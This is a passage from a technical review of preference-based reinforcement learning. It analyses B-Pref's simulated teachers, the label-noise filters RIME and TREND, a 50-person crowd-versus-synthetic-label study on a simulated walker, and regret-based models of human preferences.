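The rationality constant β controls how closely the choices in step 3 follow the reward. At β = 0 each choice is a coin flip, and as β grows the choices approach the oracle's. The discounting imitates a viewer who mostly remembers the end of a clip. It multiplies the last step's reward by 1, the one before by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the total weight.

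Rewards differ in size between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set the thresholds to a tenth of the current agent's average reward over the length of one segment. If an agent averages 600 points in a 1,000-step episode and segments are 50 steps long, it earns an average of 30 per segment, and the threshold is 3.

Suppose this agent produces two 50-step clips. In the "steady" clip the robot creeps forward throughout and earns 0.05 per step, a total of 2.5. In the "late" clip it lies still for 40 steps and then earns 0.15 per step, a total of 1.5. With discounting, the steady clip is worth only 0.50 and the late clip 0.98. The six teachers then answer as follows:

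| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | steady |
| Stoc | β = 1 | steady with probability 0.73, otherwise late |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | steady with probability 0.9, otherwise late |
| Skip | skip threshold of 3 | none |
| Equal | tie threshold of 3 | tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | late |

Stoc errs mostly on pairs with similar totals, while Mistake errs equally often on all pairs. If the totals differed by 10, Stoc would choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 pairs, and Mistake once in ten. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that Mistake therefore produces labels that no reward function can explain. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a 90% preference for A over B only if their rewards differ by 2.2, and the same is true of B and C. The rewards of A and C must then differ by 4.4, which implies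 a 99% preference, but Mistake chooses A over C only 90% of the time.

### Results on four tasks

In two of the tasks, a robot walks on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm presses a button (Button Press) or sweeps an object into a hole (Sweep Into). The agents observed joint angles and positions instead of images. Budgets ran from 500 to 2,000 labels for the walking tasks and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the arm tasks. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, a rebuilt version of the 2017 method, with ten runs per setting. PEBBLE did better in most settings, especially on the arm tasks.

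Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are never wrong, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On Quadruped, agents did better with Skip or Equal than with Oracle.

Lee and colleagues published these scores as charts. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues later ran the released PEBBLE code with most of the same teachers and reported the average scores over five runs as numbers in *RIME* (2024). They replaced Sweep Into with a hammering task and did not test Stoc. The walking scores below are returns out of a possible 1,000, and the arm scores are success rates.

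| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% |

When 10% of the labels were wrong, the Quadruped score fell by more than half. On Button Press, the success rate was 93% with 10% of the labels wrong, but 22% with 20% wrong. Such errors had done little harm in most Atari games, probably because the agents had first learned to play by imitating an expert.

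The advantage of skipping and tying is less certain. The oracle runs on Quadruped had a standard deviation of 194, so a gap of 120 to 160 points between averages of five runs could be partly luck, though the same pattern appeared in the original ten-run experiment. The advantage also depends on the algorithm. With MRN, a variant of PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues found that the oracle did slightly better than Equal and Skip on Quadruped and much better on Hammer.

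Even with perfect labels, agents often performed much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran B-Pref's code with oracle labels, ten runs per setting. With 500 labels, PEBBLE's normalised return was 0.74 on Walker and 0.56 on Quadruped. With 10,000, it was 0.66 on Button Press and 0.28 on Sweep Into. PrefPPO's figures, in the same order, were 0.95, 0.80, 0.18 and 0.16. These ratios are not directly comparable with B-Pref's, which compare agents at the end of training. A later version of the work, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), defines the ratio as an average over all of training, so a slow start lowers it.

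### What a perfect label leaves out

An oracle gives the same label whether the better segment's total true reward is higher by 0.001 or by 100. The loss has no term for the size of this difference, so training pushes the two predicted sums apart in the same way in both cases.

If errors become rarer as the difference between two segments grows, their frequency would reveal the size of the difference, as in the earlier example of the gamble. Over many similar pairs, Stoc would choose the better segment 50.025% of the time for a true difference of 0.001, 73% for a difference of 1, and 88% for a difference of 2. The reward model can match these frequencies only by getting the differences right. But this works only within a limited range, since differences of 10 and 100 both produce almost perfect agreement. It also takes a lot of labels to tell 73% from 88%. In B-Pref's experiments, the wrong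 answers evidently harmed learning more than the information in them helped.

Perfect labels don't indicate how large the rewards should be. Once a reward model ranks every labelled pair correctly, scaling up its rewards always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite scale. For a pair whose predicted reward sums differ by 1, the loss is 0.31. Doubling all the rewards lowers it to 0.13, and multiplying the original rewards by ten lowers it to 0.00005.

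The scale has to come instead from regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a network from fitting its data too closely. In B-Pref, the tanh function limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so the sum over 50 steps can't exceed 50. Limiting the number of training updates has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues found that the learned rewards followed the true reward reasonably well, but on a different scale.

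Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy earns the most, so the wrong overall scale is often harmless. But it can affect training in PEBBLE, whose learning algorithm also gives the agent a bonus for varied actions. Larger rewards make that bonus matter less unless the algorithm adjusts the bonus's weight.

Errors in the relative sizes of rewards are more serious, because they can change which policy is best. Perfect labels constrain these sizes somewhat, since each label compares sums of rewards. If a segment with one large reward beats a segment with three small ones, the large reward must be more than three times the small one. But the data must contain such pairs for the labels to provide this constraint, as with the reward for surfacing in Seaquest.

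When an oracle must choose between two nearly identical clips, its label trains the reward model to separate them, possibly by an irrelevant detail. A tie instead indicates that the difference is small, which may be why ties helped on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but one of their results fits it. With the Equal teacher on Quadruped, choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than choosing at random, and the agents still reached higher returns.

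### Filtering out wrong labels

The simplest defence against wrong labels is to make the reward model less confident in all labels, for example by treating a label of 1 as 0.95 and a label of 0 as 0.05. This is the 10% allowance from 2017 in another form. Lee and colleagues found that it barely helped with the Mistake teacher. Cheng and colleagues found no benefit on Walker with 30% wrong labels, where PEBBLE scored 425 with the adjustment and 431 without it.

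Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, tries to identify the wrong labels. Neural networks usually learn the pattern behind most of their examples before they memorise the exceptions, so wrong labels tend to have a high loss early on. If the loss on every correct label is at most 0.1, the reward model gives each correct label a probability of at least 0.905. The opposite label then has a probability of at most 0.095 and a loss of at least 2.35. RIME calculates its loss threshold from this relationship, using the highest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous round. It then adds an allowance for unfamiliar behaviour and reduces that allowance as training goes on.

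RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold. If the loss is above 6.9, meaning the reward model gives the label a probability of less than one in a thousand, RIME flips the label and trains on it too. It leaves out labels with losses in between. The filter needs a sensible reward model from the start, so RIME first trains the model to predict the exploration bonus that PEBBLE gives its agents before labelling begins.

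With 10% wrong labels, RIME scored 484 on Quadruped and 909 on Walker, while PEBBLE scored 292 and 749. With 30% wrong labels and twice the label budget, RIME scored 741 on Walker, compared with PEBBLE's 431, and succeeded at Button Press 80% of the time, compared with PEBBLE's 22%. With 45% wrong labels, RIME failed on Walker, scoring 164, and ten times as many labels raised its score to only 313.

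A single reward model can reinforce its own mistakes if it repeatedly selects training labels that match its predictions. To avoid this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trained three reward models from different starting weights. Each model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss, and the next model trains on them. On Button Press with 40% wrong labels, PEBBLE failed completely, while this exchange raised the success rate to about 40%. Adding a single expert demonstration raised it to about 90%, which supports the idea that demonstrations protected the Atari agents.

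### Do random flips resemble human error?

These tests of RIME and TREND mostly use the Mistake teacher's kind of error, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Lee and colleagues caution that each teacher on its own "may not exactly model real human behavior". They changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect and suggested combining several to make more complex teachers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does this by applying all five imperfections to every pair.

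Even combined, however, they don't supply a different goal, such as the Pong labeller's preference for hitting the ball.

People are also unlikely to make mistakes evenly across all pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs, such as similar-looking clips or those on which the reward model was least certain. They compared eight such patterns of error with random flips on three robots. The concentrated errors led to lower returns than random flips in 20 of the 24 comparisons at an error rate of 10%, but in only 11 at a rate of 20%. The averages come from five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

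The harm depended on which pairs had wrong labels. On a running robot with 30% errors, RIME scored 473 with random flips and 182 when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model found hardest to separate. The model makes no firm prediction about those pairs, so the filter has little basis for rejecting a wrong label. On Walker with 40% errors, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on pairs with similar states and actions, compared with 120 for random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that confusing two similar clips does little damage because their rewards are similar.

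Labels from real people give a more direct check. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no robotics background to train the simulated hopper to do backflips, with 100 labels per algorithm. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly beat PEBBLE. The 40% figure probably overstates the students' mistakes, because some of the disagreement may come from faults in the hand-written reward. In 2017, a hand-written reward for the same trick produced a less elegant flip than human labels did.

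*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even higher disagreement on two datasets from a simulated robot hand that turns a pen. The human labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one and 55% in the other. The paper treats this as noise and compares it with random flips, but labelling every pair by coin toss would produce only about 50% disagreement. Unless the excess is due to chance, the annotators were consistently judging by something other than the reward, or the reward function is a poor measure of how well the hand handles the pen.

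Different people may also judge by different standards. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model designed for this. It contains four sub-networks, called experts, which can learn different ways of judging a segment. Another network computes each expert's weight from the whole segment, and the final reward is the weighted average of the experts' outputs. The aim is to avoid merging preferences for stability and speed, for example, into a compromise that fits neither.

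The researchers trained agents on fixed recordings of simulated robots, using labels from 100 crowd workers for the running and hopping tasks. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on those tasks, and the same model with a single expert averaged 77.4. An ordinary reward model that scores each step separately averaged 60.7, or 67.3 with an adapted version of RIME's filter. More of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore came from using the whole segment than from having several experts.

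On three of five robot-arm tasks, RIME's filter did slightly worse than no filter. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter discarded labels for pairs that were informative but hard to judge. The original RIME's settings make this plausible. On Walker, its threshold settled at 0.97, which excludes any label to which the reward model assigns a probability below 38%. A filter this strict removes many labels that only mildly contradict the model's prediction, including correct ones.

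Yuan and colleagues also tested both kinds of imperfection on the running and hopping tasks. When they flipped extra labels at random, RIME's filter worked best, and its score fell by about 2.5 points for every additional 10% of labels flipped, compared with 3.4 for PrefMoE and 6.8 for the single-expert model. When they drew the same number of labels from 100 people instead of 10, RIME's score fell noticeably while PrefMoE's hardly changed. A test that used only random flips would therefore have ranked RIME as the most robust method, even though it coped worse than PrefMoE with disagreement between people.

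## A direct comparison of crowd labels and synthetic labels on a simulated walker

Earlier comparisons of human and synthetic labels relied on one person or a few contractors per run, so one labeller's habits could shape a whole result. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, collected labels from 50 people for every pair of clips. Agents trained on the crowd's labels performed about as well as agents trained on an oracle's labels until labelling ended, then fell behind.

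### Fifty people per pair

The experiment used standing, walking and running tasks for a simulated two-legged walker. For each task, the team trained agents on the true reward, a reward learned from the oracle's labels, and a reward learned from the crowd's labels. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps, with ten seeds per condition.

The agents explored without any labels for the first 10,000 steps. Labelling rounds then took place every 20,000 steps, from step 10,000 until the tenth and last round at step 190,000. Each round added 100 labelled pairs, for a label budget of 1,000. For the remaining 310,000 steps, 62% of training, the agents learned from a reward model that no longer changed.

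In each round, the team sent 200 pairs to the crowd. People watched two clips side by side, read a description of the task, and chose the first clip, the second, "equal" or "cannot tell". The walking instructions came from the 2017 robot experiments, and the team wrote similar ones for standing and running. The majority answer became the label. If the majority chose "cannot tell", the team dropped the pair, which happened at most 27 times in a round. Each run then used 100 of the remaining pairs, chosen at random. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. At four seconds each, a typical speed for the 2017 raters, these would take over 300 hours.

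The ten crowd-labelled runs of a task evidently shared one pool of labelled pairs, since labelling each run separately would have required several times as many judgements. The runs therefore repeat the training with different seeds but not the collection of labels. If one round contained unhelpful clips, it would have harmed the results of all ten runs.

The reward model was also more elaborate than PEBBLE's, so the results may not carry over to simpler methods. Besides fitting the labels, it learned to predict which state follows each action, using all the agent's experience, not only the labelled clips.

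### Close until the labelling stopped

The scores below are normalised returns, averaged over each period.

| Steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | crowd | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | synthetic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

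Up to step 190,000, the agents trained on crowd labels and those trained on synthetic labels never differed by more than 0.02. After that, the agents trained on synthetic labels led by 0.35 on standing, 0.11 on walking and 0.07 on running.

The crowd-trained agents' averages rose on all three tasks, although Metcalf and colleagues describe a drop in performance after the last round. On walking and running, these agents kept improving but ended up below the agents trained on synthetic labels. On standing, they stalled, while the agents trained on synthetic labels came close to matching the true reward. Most of the evidence for a serious late gap therefore comes from the standing task.

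The paper gives a spread next to each average, for example 0.03 for standing with synthetic labels after step 190,000. These spreads include the change in the score over time as well as differences between seeds. For standing with synthetic labels, the two periods have averages of 0.60 and 0.96, and pooling them gives a spread of 0.21 for the whole run, which matches the paper. The same calculation reproduces the other whole-run spreads to within rounding. The table therefore doesn't show separately how much the ten runs differed from one another, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.07 on running would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

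The group's own earlier results are another reason for caution. In their paper on dynamics-aware rewards, Metcalf and colleagues reported a score of 0.90 on walking with an oracle's labels, using the same kind of reward model, task and label budget. The corresponding score in the crowd study was 0.77, a difference twice as large as the gap between crowd and synthetic labels over the whole walking run. Details of the set-up can evidently affect the score more than who does the labelling, at least on this task.

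### After the first round alone

In the first round, both kinds of labels covered the same clips, because no agent had yet learned anything about its task. The crowd judged 200 pairs three times, once for each task. The team dropped 27 pairs that people couldn't judge and had the oracle label the remaining 173. It then trained a separate reward model on each set of labels and let the agents learn for 20,000 steps.

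| Task | Crowd | Synthetic | Pairs with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the labels differed. The crowd's labels performed better than the synthetic ones on every task. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that human labels work better early in training, when the behaviour still looks mostly random.

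However, a normalised return near 1 means little at this stage. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, and after 20,000 steps the agent with the true reward had probably barely begun to learn it, so an agent that had learned nothing could have had a similar return. The main experiment supports this interpretation. The crowd-trained running agents averaged only 0.40 up to step 190,000, so their normalised return must have fallen well below 1 once the agent with the true reward started to improve. The normalised return for walking also fell, from 0.87 after the first round to an average of 0.56.

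The early lead also had little effect on the run as a whole. A lead of 0.18 over 20,000 of the first 190,000 steps adds about 0.02 to the average for that period, which is the crowd's entire advantage on walking over those steps.

The team also infers that human labels help more on easier tasks, but its results don't fit this pattern well. The team describes standing as easy for the learning algorithm and running as difficult, yet crowd labels had their largest lead over synthetic labels on walking. Even if the results did fit, three tasks with one robot would be weak evidence for the claim.

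They also conclude that agents can perform similarly even when their labels don't match closely. They point to running, which had the lowest share of matching labels and the smallest difference in scores. This example is weak evidence if neither running agent had learned much yet. The main experiment is better evidence, because the two groups of agents scored similarly for 190,000 steps even though people and the oracle continued to disagree on some pairs.

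### Did ties help the crowd?

The crowd often declared ties, and the oracle never did in this round. Two clips almost never have exactly equal totals, so the oracle has to rank them even if both show a robot thrashing on the floor. Every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch, so the 58% match on running doesn't mean that people chose the opposite clip in the other 42% of pairs.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain the crowd's early lead, which fits the good results of B-Pref's tying teacher on the four-legged robot.

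They also found that people's preferences in the first round were mostly weak. They scored each pair by how unevenly the votes fell. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of the vote for the two clips, the score is

agreement = (√2 · √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1) / (√2 − 1)

An even split scores 0 and a unanimous choice scores 1. (The paper's formula multiplies by √2 − 1, which would cap the score at 0.17, so it evidently should divide instead.) Most pairs scored below 0.4, which the team calls a weak preference. But a 40 to 10 split between two clips scores 0.40, so "weak" includes some fairly clear majorities.

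The team trained the reward model only on the majority's answer, so a pair that people split 26 to 24 got the same label as a pair on which all 50 agreed. Weak preferences could therefore help the agent only on pairs where "equal" won the vote. The team could have kept the strength of each preference by using the vote shares as targets in the loss, which for the 26 to 24 split would be 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 1 and 0.

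The dynamics-aware paper allows a rough check, because Metcalf and colleagues tested the method with B-Pref's simulated teachers. With 1,000 labels on walking, it scored 0.90 with the oracle and 0.91 with the tying teacher. With 200 labels it scored 0.74 and 0.79, and with 50 labels the oracle did better, 0.66 against 0.60. Plain PEBBLE benefited more from ties, improving from 0.52 to 0.67 with 200 labels. Ties therefore seem to give only a small advantage with the reward model that the crowd study used, much smaller than the crowd's 0.18 lead on walking.

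This check isn't decisive, because its scores are averages over a whole run, which would dilute a brief early advantage. That teacher also declared a tie only when the totals were within 0.5% of the agent's recent average return, whereas people may tie clips that differ by much more. A direct test of the explanation would take the oracle's first-round labels and insert ties on the pairs that the crowd had tied, but the team doesn't report one.

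### Agreement between people

With 50 answers per pair, the team could also measure how far people agreed with one another, known as inter-annotator agreement. They used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer about a pair, averaged over all pairs. Pₑ is the probability that their answers would match if everyone answered at random, in the same overall proportions as the real answers. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

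Suppose 40% of all answers favour the first clip, 40% favour the second, 15% are ties and 5% are "cannot tell". Then Pₑ = 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.345. Two people would give the same answer 41% of the time if κ were 0.1, and 64% of the time if κ were 0.45.

Across all three tasks, κ rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. People therefore barely agreed in the first round, when their labels beat the oracle's, and agreed most in the last round, just before their agents fell behind.

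This rise in agreement is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation of the late gap. Metcalf and colleagues propose that once an agent's behaviour resembles the target, people struggle to tell which clip is better and can't guide the agent any further. Elsewhere in the paper, they infer from the rising agreement and falling number of ties that choosing became easier as training went on. If people had found late clips hard to tell apart, they should have split their votes or declared more ties. Ties on walking and running did increase temporarily midway through training, but they fell again before the last round.

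Agreement shows that people apply a similar standard, but that standard can differ from the true reward. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most standing pairs, while strong and weak agreement were about equally common on the other two tasks. Yet standing had the lowest match with the oracle across training, and by far the largest late gap. The most likely explanation is that people shared an idea of good standing that differed from the task's reward, much as the Pong labeller of 2018 valued hitting the ball. They might, for example, have favoured a robot that kept still over one that held its body slightly higher, but the study doesn't examine what they were looking for.

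The team's explanation fits walking better than standing or running. In walking, agreement between the crowd and the oracle fell in the last two rounds, at about the time the agents' scores began to diverge. In standing and running, agreement rose slightly towards the end, so the three gaps may not have a single cause.

### Training only on pairs where people agreed

If disagreement between people is a sign of bad labels, removing the disputed pairs should help. The team tested this on the first round by training agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scores, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100.

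| Task | Random pairs | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results, as expected. But the highest-agreement pairs also did worse than randomly chosen pairs on standing and walking, by a wide margin on walking. They did slightly better on running, but a ratio of 1.08 at this stage is no more informative than 1.01.

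One reason may be that people agree most on obvious pairs, and the reward model has little left to learn from those. Another may be that selecting for high scores removes ties, including those on which everyone agreed. The score measures distance from an even split, so a pair that all 50 people call a tie scores 0, the same as a pair that divides them 25 to 25. If a moderate number of ties helps the reward model, the high-agreement set would have lost a benefit that the random set kept.

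The available clips also limited the test. In the first round, only about 30 pairs per task showed even moderate agreement, with a κ of around 0.5, so people disputed most of the pairs in the "highest agreement" set. The highest and lowest sets also shared 27 pairs because there were only 173 to choose from. Filtering might work differently in the last rounds, when agreement was higher and the late gap was about to open, but the team didn't try it there.

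### Other possible causes of the late gap

After the first round, each agent produced its own clips. A small difference between the early reward models leads the agents to behave differently, which changes the clips and their labels and makes the next reward models differ more. By the tenth round, the two conditions differed in the behaviour being labelled as well as in the labels, so the late scores alone can't separate these effects.

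The team already had most of what they needed to tell whether the clips or the crowd's labels were at fault. They had the oracle label every pair that the crowd had labelled, in all ten rounds, to calculate how often the labels matched. They could have trained new reward models on those oracle labels and compared them with the crowd's, as they did for the first round. If agents trained with the new models had also stalled at standing, the fault would have been in the clips, whereas success would have meant it was in the crowd's labels.

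The scoring also favours synthetic labels, because the team scored agents with the task's hand-written reward, which the oracle also used. If the crowd wanted something slightly different, an agent that did exactly what the crowd wanted would lose points. One of the paper's examples makes this plausible. The agent that learned "walking" from people was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once, and the "running" agent may have been walking. Nobody asked the crowd to compare the finished agents, so a lower score doesn't establish that people would have liked the crowd-trained agents less.

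The end of labelling also cannot explain the gap by itself, since both reward models stopped changing at step 190,000. It may have exposed a weakness in the model trained on crowd labels, with no further rounds of labelling to correct it.

### A crowd's label and one person's label

A majority vote removes most careless mistakes. If each of 50 people independently picks the wrong clip 30% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 0.2% of pairs. Ibarz and colleagues did not use a majority vote, and they estimated that their labellers got 5% to 10% of pairs wrong.

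The crowd's remaining differences from the oracle were therefore mostly ties and shared judgements, which seem to do less damage than random errors. In the dynamics-aware paper, Metcalf and colleagues found that reversing 10% of the oracle's labels lowered the walking score from 0.90 to 0.77. In the crowd study, people and the oracle gave different labels to 25% of the walking pairs in the first round, but using the crowd's labels lowered the score by only 0.06 over the whole run. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different baselines, but it suggests that people and the oracle differed mainly on pairs where the label mattered little.

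Majority voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake or want something other than what the true reward measures. In that case, 50 votes give the reward model labels that are very consistent but wrong.

Most projects can't afford to have 50 people label each pair. With a κ of about 0.1, one person's answers in the first round would often have contradicted the majority's. The crowd's early lead might therefore have shrunk or disappeared with only one labeller. The team had all the individual votes but doesn't report training an agent on one person's answers. Their results are probably too optimistic for a project with one labeller.

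### Are synthetic labels good enough for developing methods?

In their abstract, Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop methods and run ablations. At the end of the paper, they warn that conclusions drawn from synthetic labels "may not generalize to human labellers", because the crowd's reward models captured the target behaviour less well. They consider such conclusions likely to hold until the last round of labelling.

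That restriction is significant because developers usually care most about how well the finished agent performs, and in this experiment the last round came only 38% of the way through training. On standing, developers relying on an experiment with synthetic labels would have expected near-perfect performance after step 190,000, but people's labels gave 0.61.

The conclusion about development also goes beyond what the team tested. Developers need to know which of two versions of a method is better. They can use synthetic labels for this, even if the labels make both versions look too good, as long as the labels rank them as human labels would. To check that, the team would have needed to train at least two methods on both kinds of labels, but they trained only one method. Rankings can change with the type of label noise. When Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE and RIME, the more robust method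 depended on whether the labels contained random errors or disagreement between people.

The study supports a narrower use of synthetic labels. If a method learns quickly from them on a simple, visible task, it will probably start to learn from a crowd's labels at a similar rate. Its final return with human labels remains uncertain, particularly if people's idea of the task differs from the hand-written reward.

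### Comparisons on other tasks

As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the walker experiment with a crowd. A few smaller studies compare human and synthetic labels on other tasks.

*MENTOR* (2024) reports a more favourable result for synthetic labels. Human and synthetic labels differed on 10% to 20% of pairs, and agents learned at similar rates from both in a robot pushing task and a maze of four rooms. The paper concludes that synthetic labels could replace human ones in its other experiments. It attributes the disagreements to human error, although the disagreement rate alone can't show which label was closer to what people wanted.

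Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found much lower agreement in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They trained a simulated drone to fly vertical loops, using 1,000 labels from one person in some runs and 1,000 synthetic labels in others. When ties are left out, the person agreed with the hand-written reward on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The person declared 76 ties and the reward produced none, the same contrast as in the walker study.

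The labeller had also written the reward. Merk and colleagues therefore argue that the disagreement reflects the limits of hand-written rewards, because viewers judge smoothness and timing as a whole. But someone who knows the task can still label inconsistently, and data from one labeller can't show whether they applied a different standard from the reward or made mistakes. The reward also penalised rapid changes in the drone's commands, which are hard to see in a 1.25-second clip, and Merk and colleagues acknowledge that people can't see such control quantities.

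Despite the low agreement, the agent trained on the person's labels flew the loop in simulation and on a real drone. This supports the claim that labels needn't match closely for an agent to learn the task. It doesn't show that human and synthetic labels worked equally well, because Merk and colleagues give no return for the human-trained agent. The labeller chose which version of that agent to fly.

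The design of other experiments with people makes it harder to compare human and synthetic labels. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers labelled clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a rough guide. The researchers also asked them to avoid ties. Both choices make human labels more like an oracle's, so a method that works with these labels may still struggle with labels from people who can't see the reward.

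Human labels often remain a secondary check. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only oracle labels in its main experiments and tests crowd labels in an appendix. It suggests that the crowd's labels may mix several standards, which could make them hard for its algorithms to fit.

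## What people judge when they compare clips: total reward or regret

Knox and colleagues argue that people comparing clips judge regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than total reward. In one of their example clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car swerves and scrapes the wall. An oracle labeller that adds up the reward inside each clip prefers the first, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash falls outside the clip. Most people would prefer the second. If Knox and colleagues are right, human labels differ systematically from the oracle's, and adding random mistakes to the oracle's labels can't reproduce the difference.

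### Two ways to score a clip

The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards at its n steps:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Regret also depends on what could happen after the clip. Let V\*(s) be the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The difference between them is the cost of choosing a, and regret adds up these costs:

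regret = sum over the clip of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

A clip in which every action is the best available has a regret of zero. If actions have no random effects, the values of the states in the middle cancel out, leaving

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

Knox and colleagues predict choices with the same logistic formula but replace the difference in partial return with the difference in regret, so the clip with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

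Suppose a van is on a straight road with its destination ten cells to the right. Each move gives a reward of −1, and arriving adds 50 and ends the episode. A coin worth 1 lies three cells to the left. The best plan is to drive right, so the starting value is 50 − 10 = 40. One clip shows the van moving three cells to the right, and the other shows it moving three cells to the left and reaching the coin.

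| | Towards the destination | To the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Value of the final state | 43 | 37 |
| Regret | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 | 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5 |

An oracle picks the coin clip, while someone who judges by regret picks the other. The logistic formula gives the coin clip a 73% chance of being preferred when it uses partial return, and less than 1% when it uses regret.

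Total reward and regret always agree on which clip is better when both clips start in the same state, involve no chance, and run to the end of the episode, which leaves no future reward to consider.

Partial return and regret also differ when chance affects the outcome. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has high regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how the researcher asks.

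### The evidence from human labels

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game much like the example. The van moved on a 10 × 10 grid with coins, roadblocks, sheep, and brick roads that carried an extra penalty. Hitting a sheep brought a penalty of 50 and ended the episode. Participants drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The team removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, leaving 50 people and 1,812 labels.

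Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which predicted the labels better. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on labels held out from fitting. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the formula gave to the person's actual answer.

| Basis of the prediction | Loss | Typical probability |
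|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the labels better than total reward did, but neither predicted them well. This is partly because of ties, each of which has a loss of at least 0.693 under any of these formulas.

The weighted mix shows more about how people judged the clips, because it gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. Pure partial return would have weights of 0, 1 and 0, and pure regret −1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the money it made on the way, but they gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires.

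The design probably favoured regret somewhat. The team chose many pairs on which the two measures disagree, so the difference in loss would be smaller on ordinary pairs. The participants also knew that the aim was to maximise the van's earnings, which encourages people to think ahead. The 2017 instructions to judge only what happens in the clip would have had the opposite effect.

Later experiments from the same research group support the main finding. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) compared people's labels with those of two programs, one that always picks the clip with the higher partial return and one that always picks the clip with less regret. In three new groups of nine or ten people with no special training in how to judge, the regret program matched 69% to 73% of the labels and the partial return program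 matched 54% to 60%.

The regret formula also tended to produce better rewards from the human labels. With the full dataset, both formulas led to near-optimal driving. When Knox and colleagues split the labels into small training sets, the regret formula succeeded more often.

The largest gap in their results has a different cause. After the team removed the pairs in which a clip ended early, the partial-return formula produced a policy far worse than random driving, while the regret formula remained almost perfect. Without those pairs, the labels couldn't determine the constant that the partial-return formula leaves open, so this failure is weak evidence about how people judge.

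### What the usual method learns from regret-based labels

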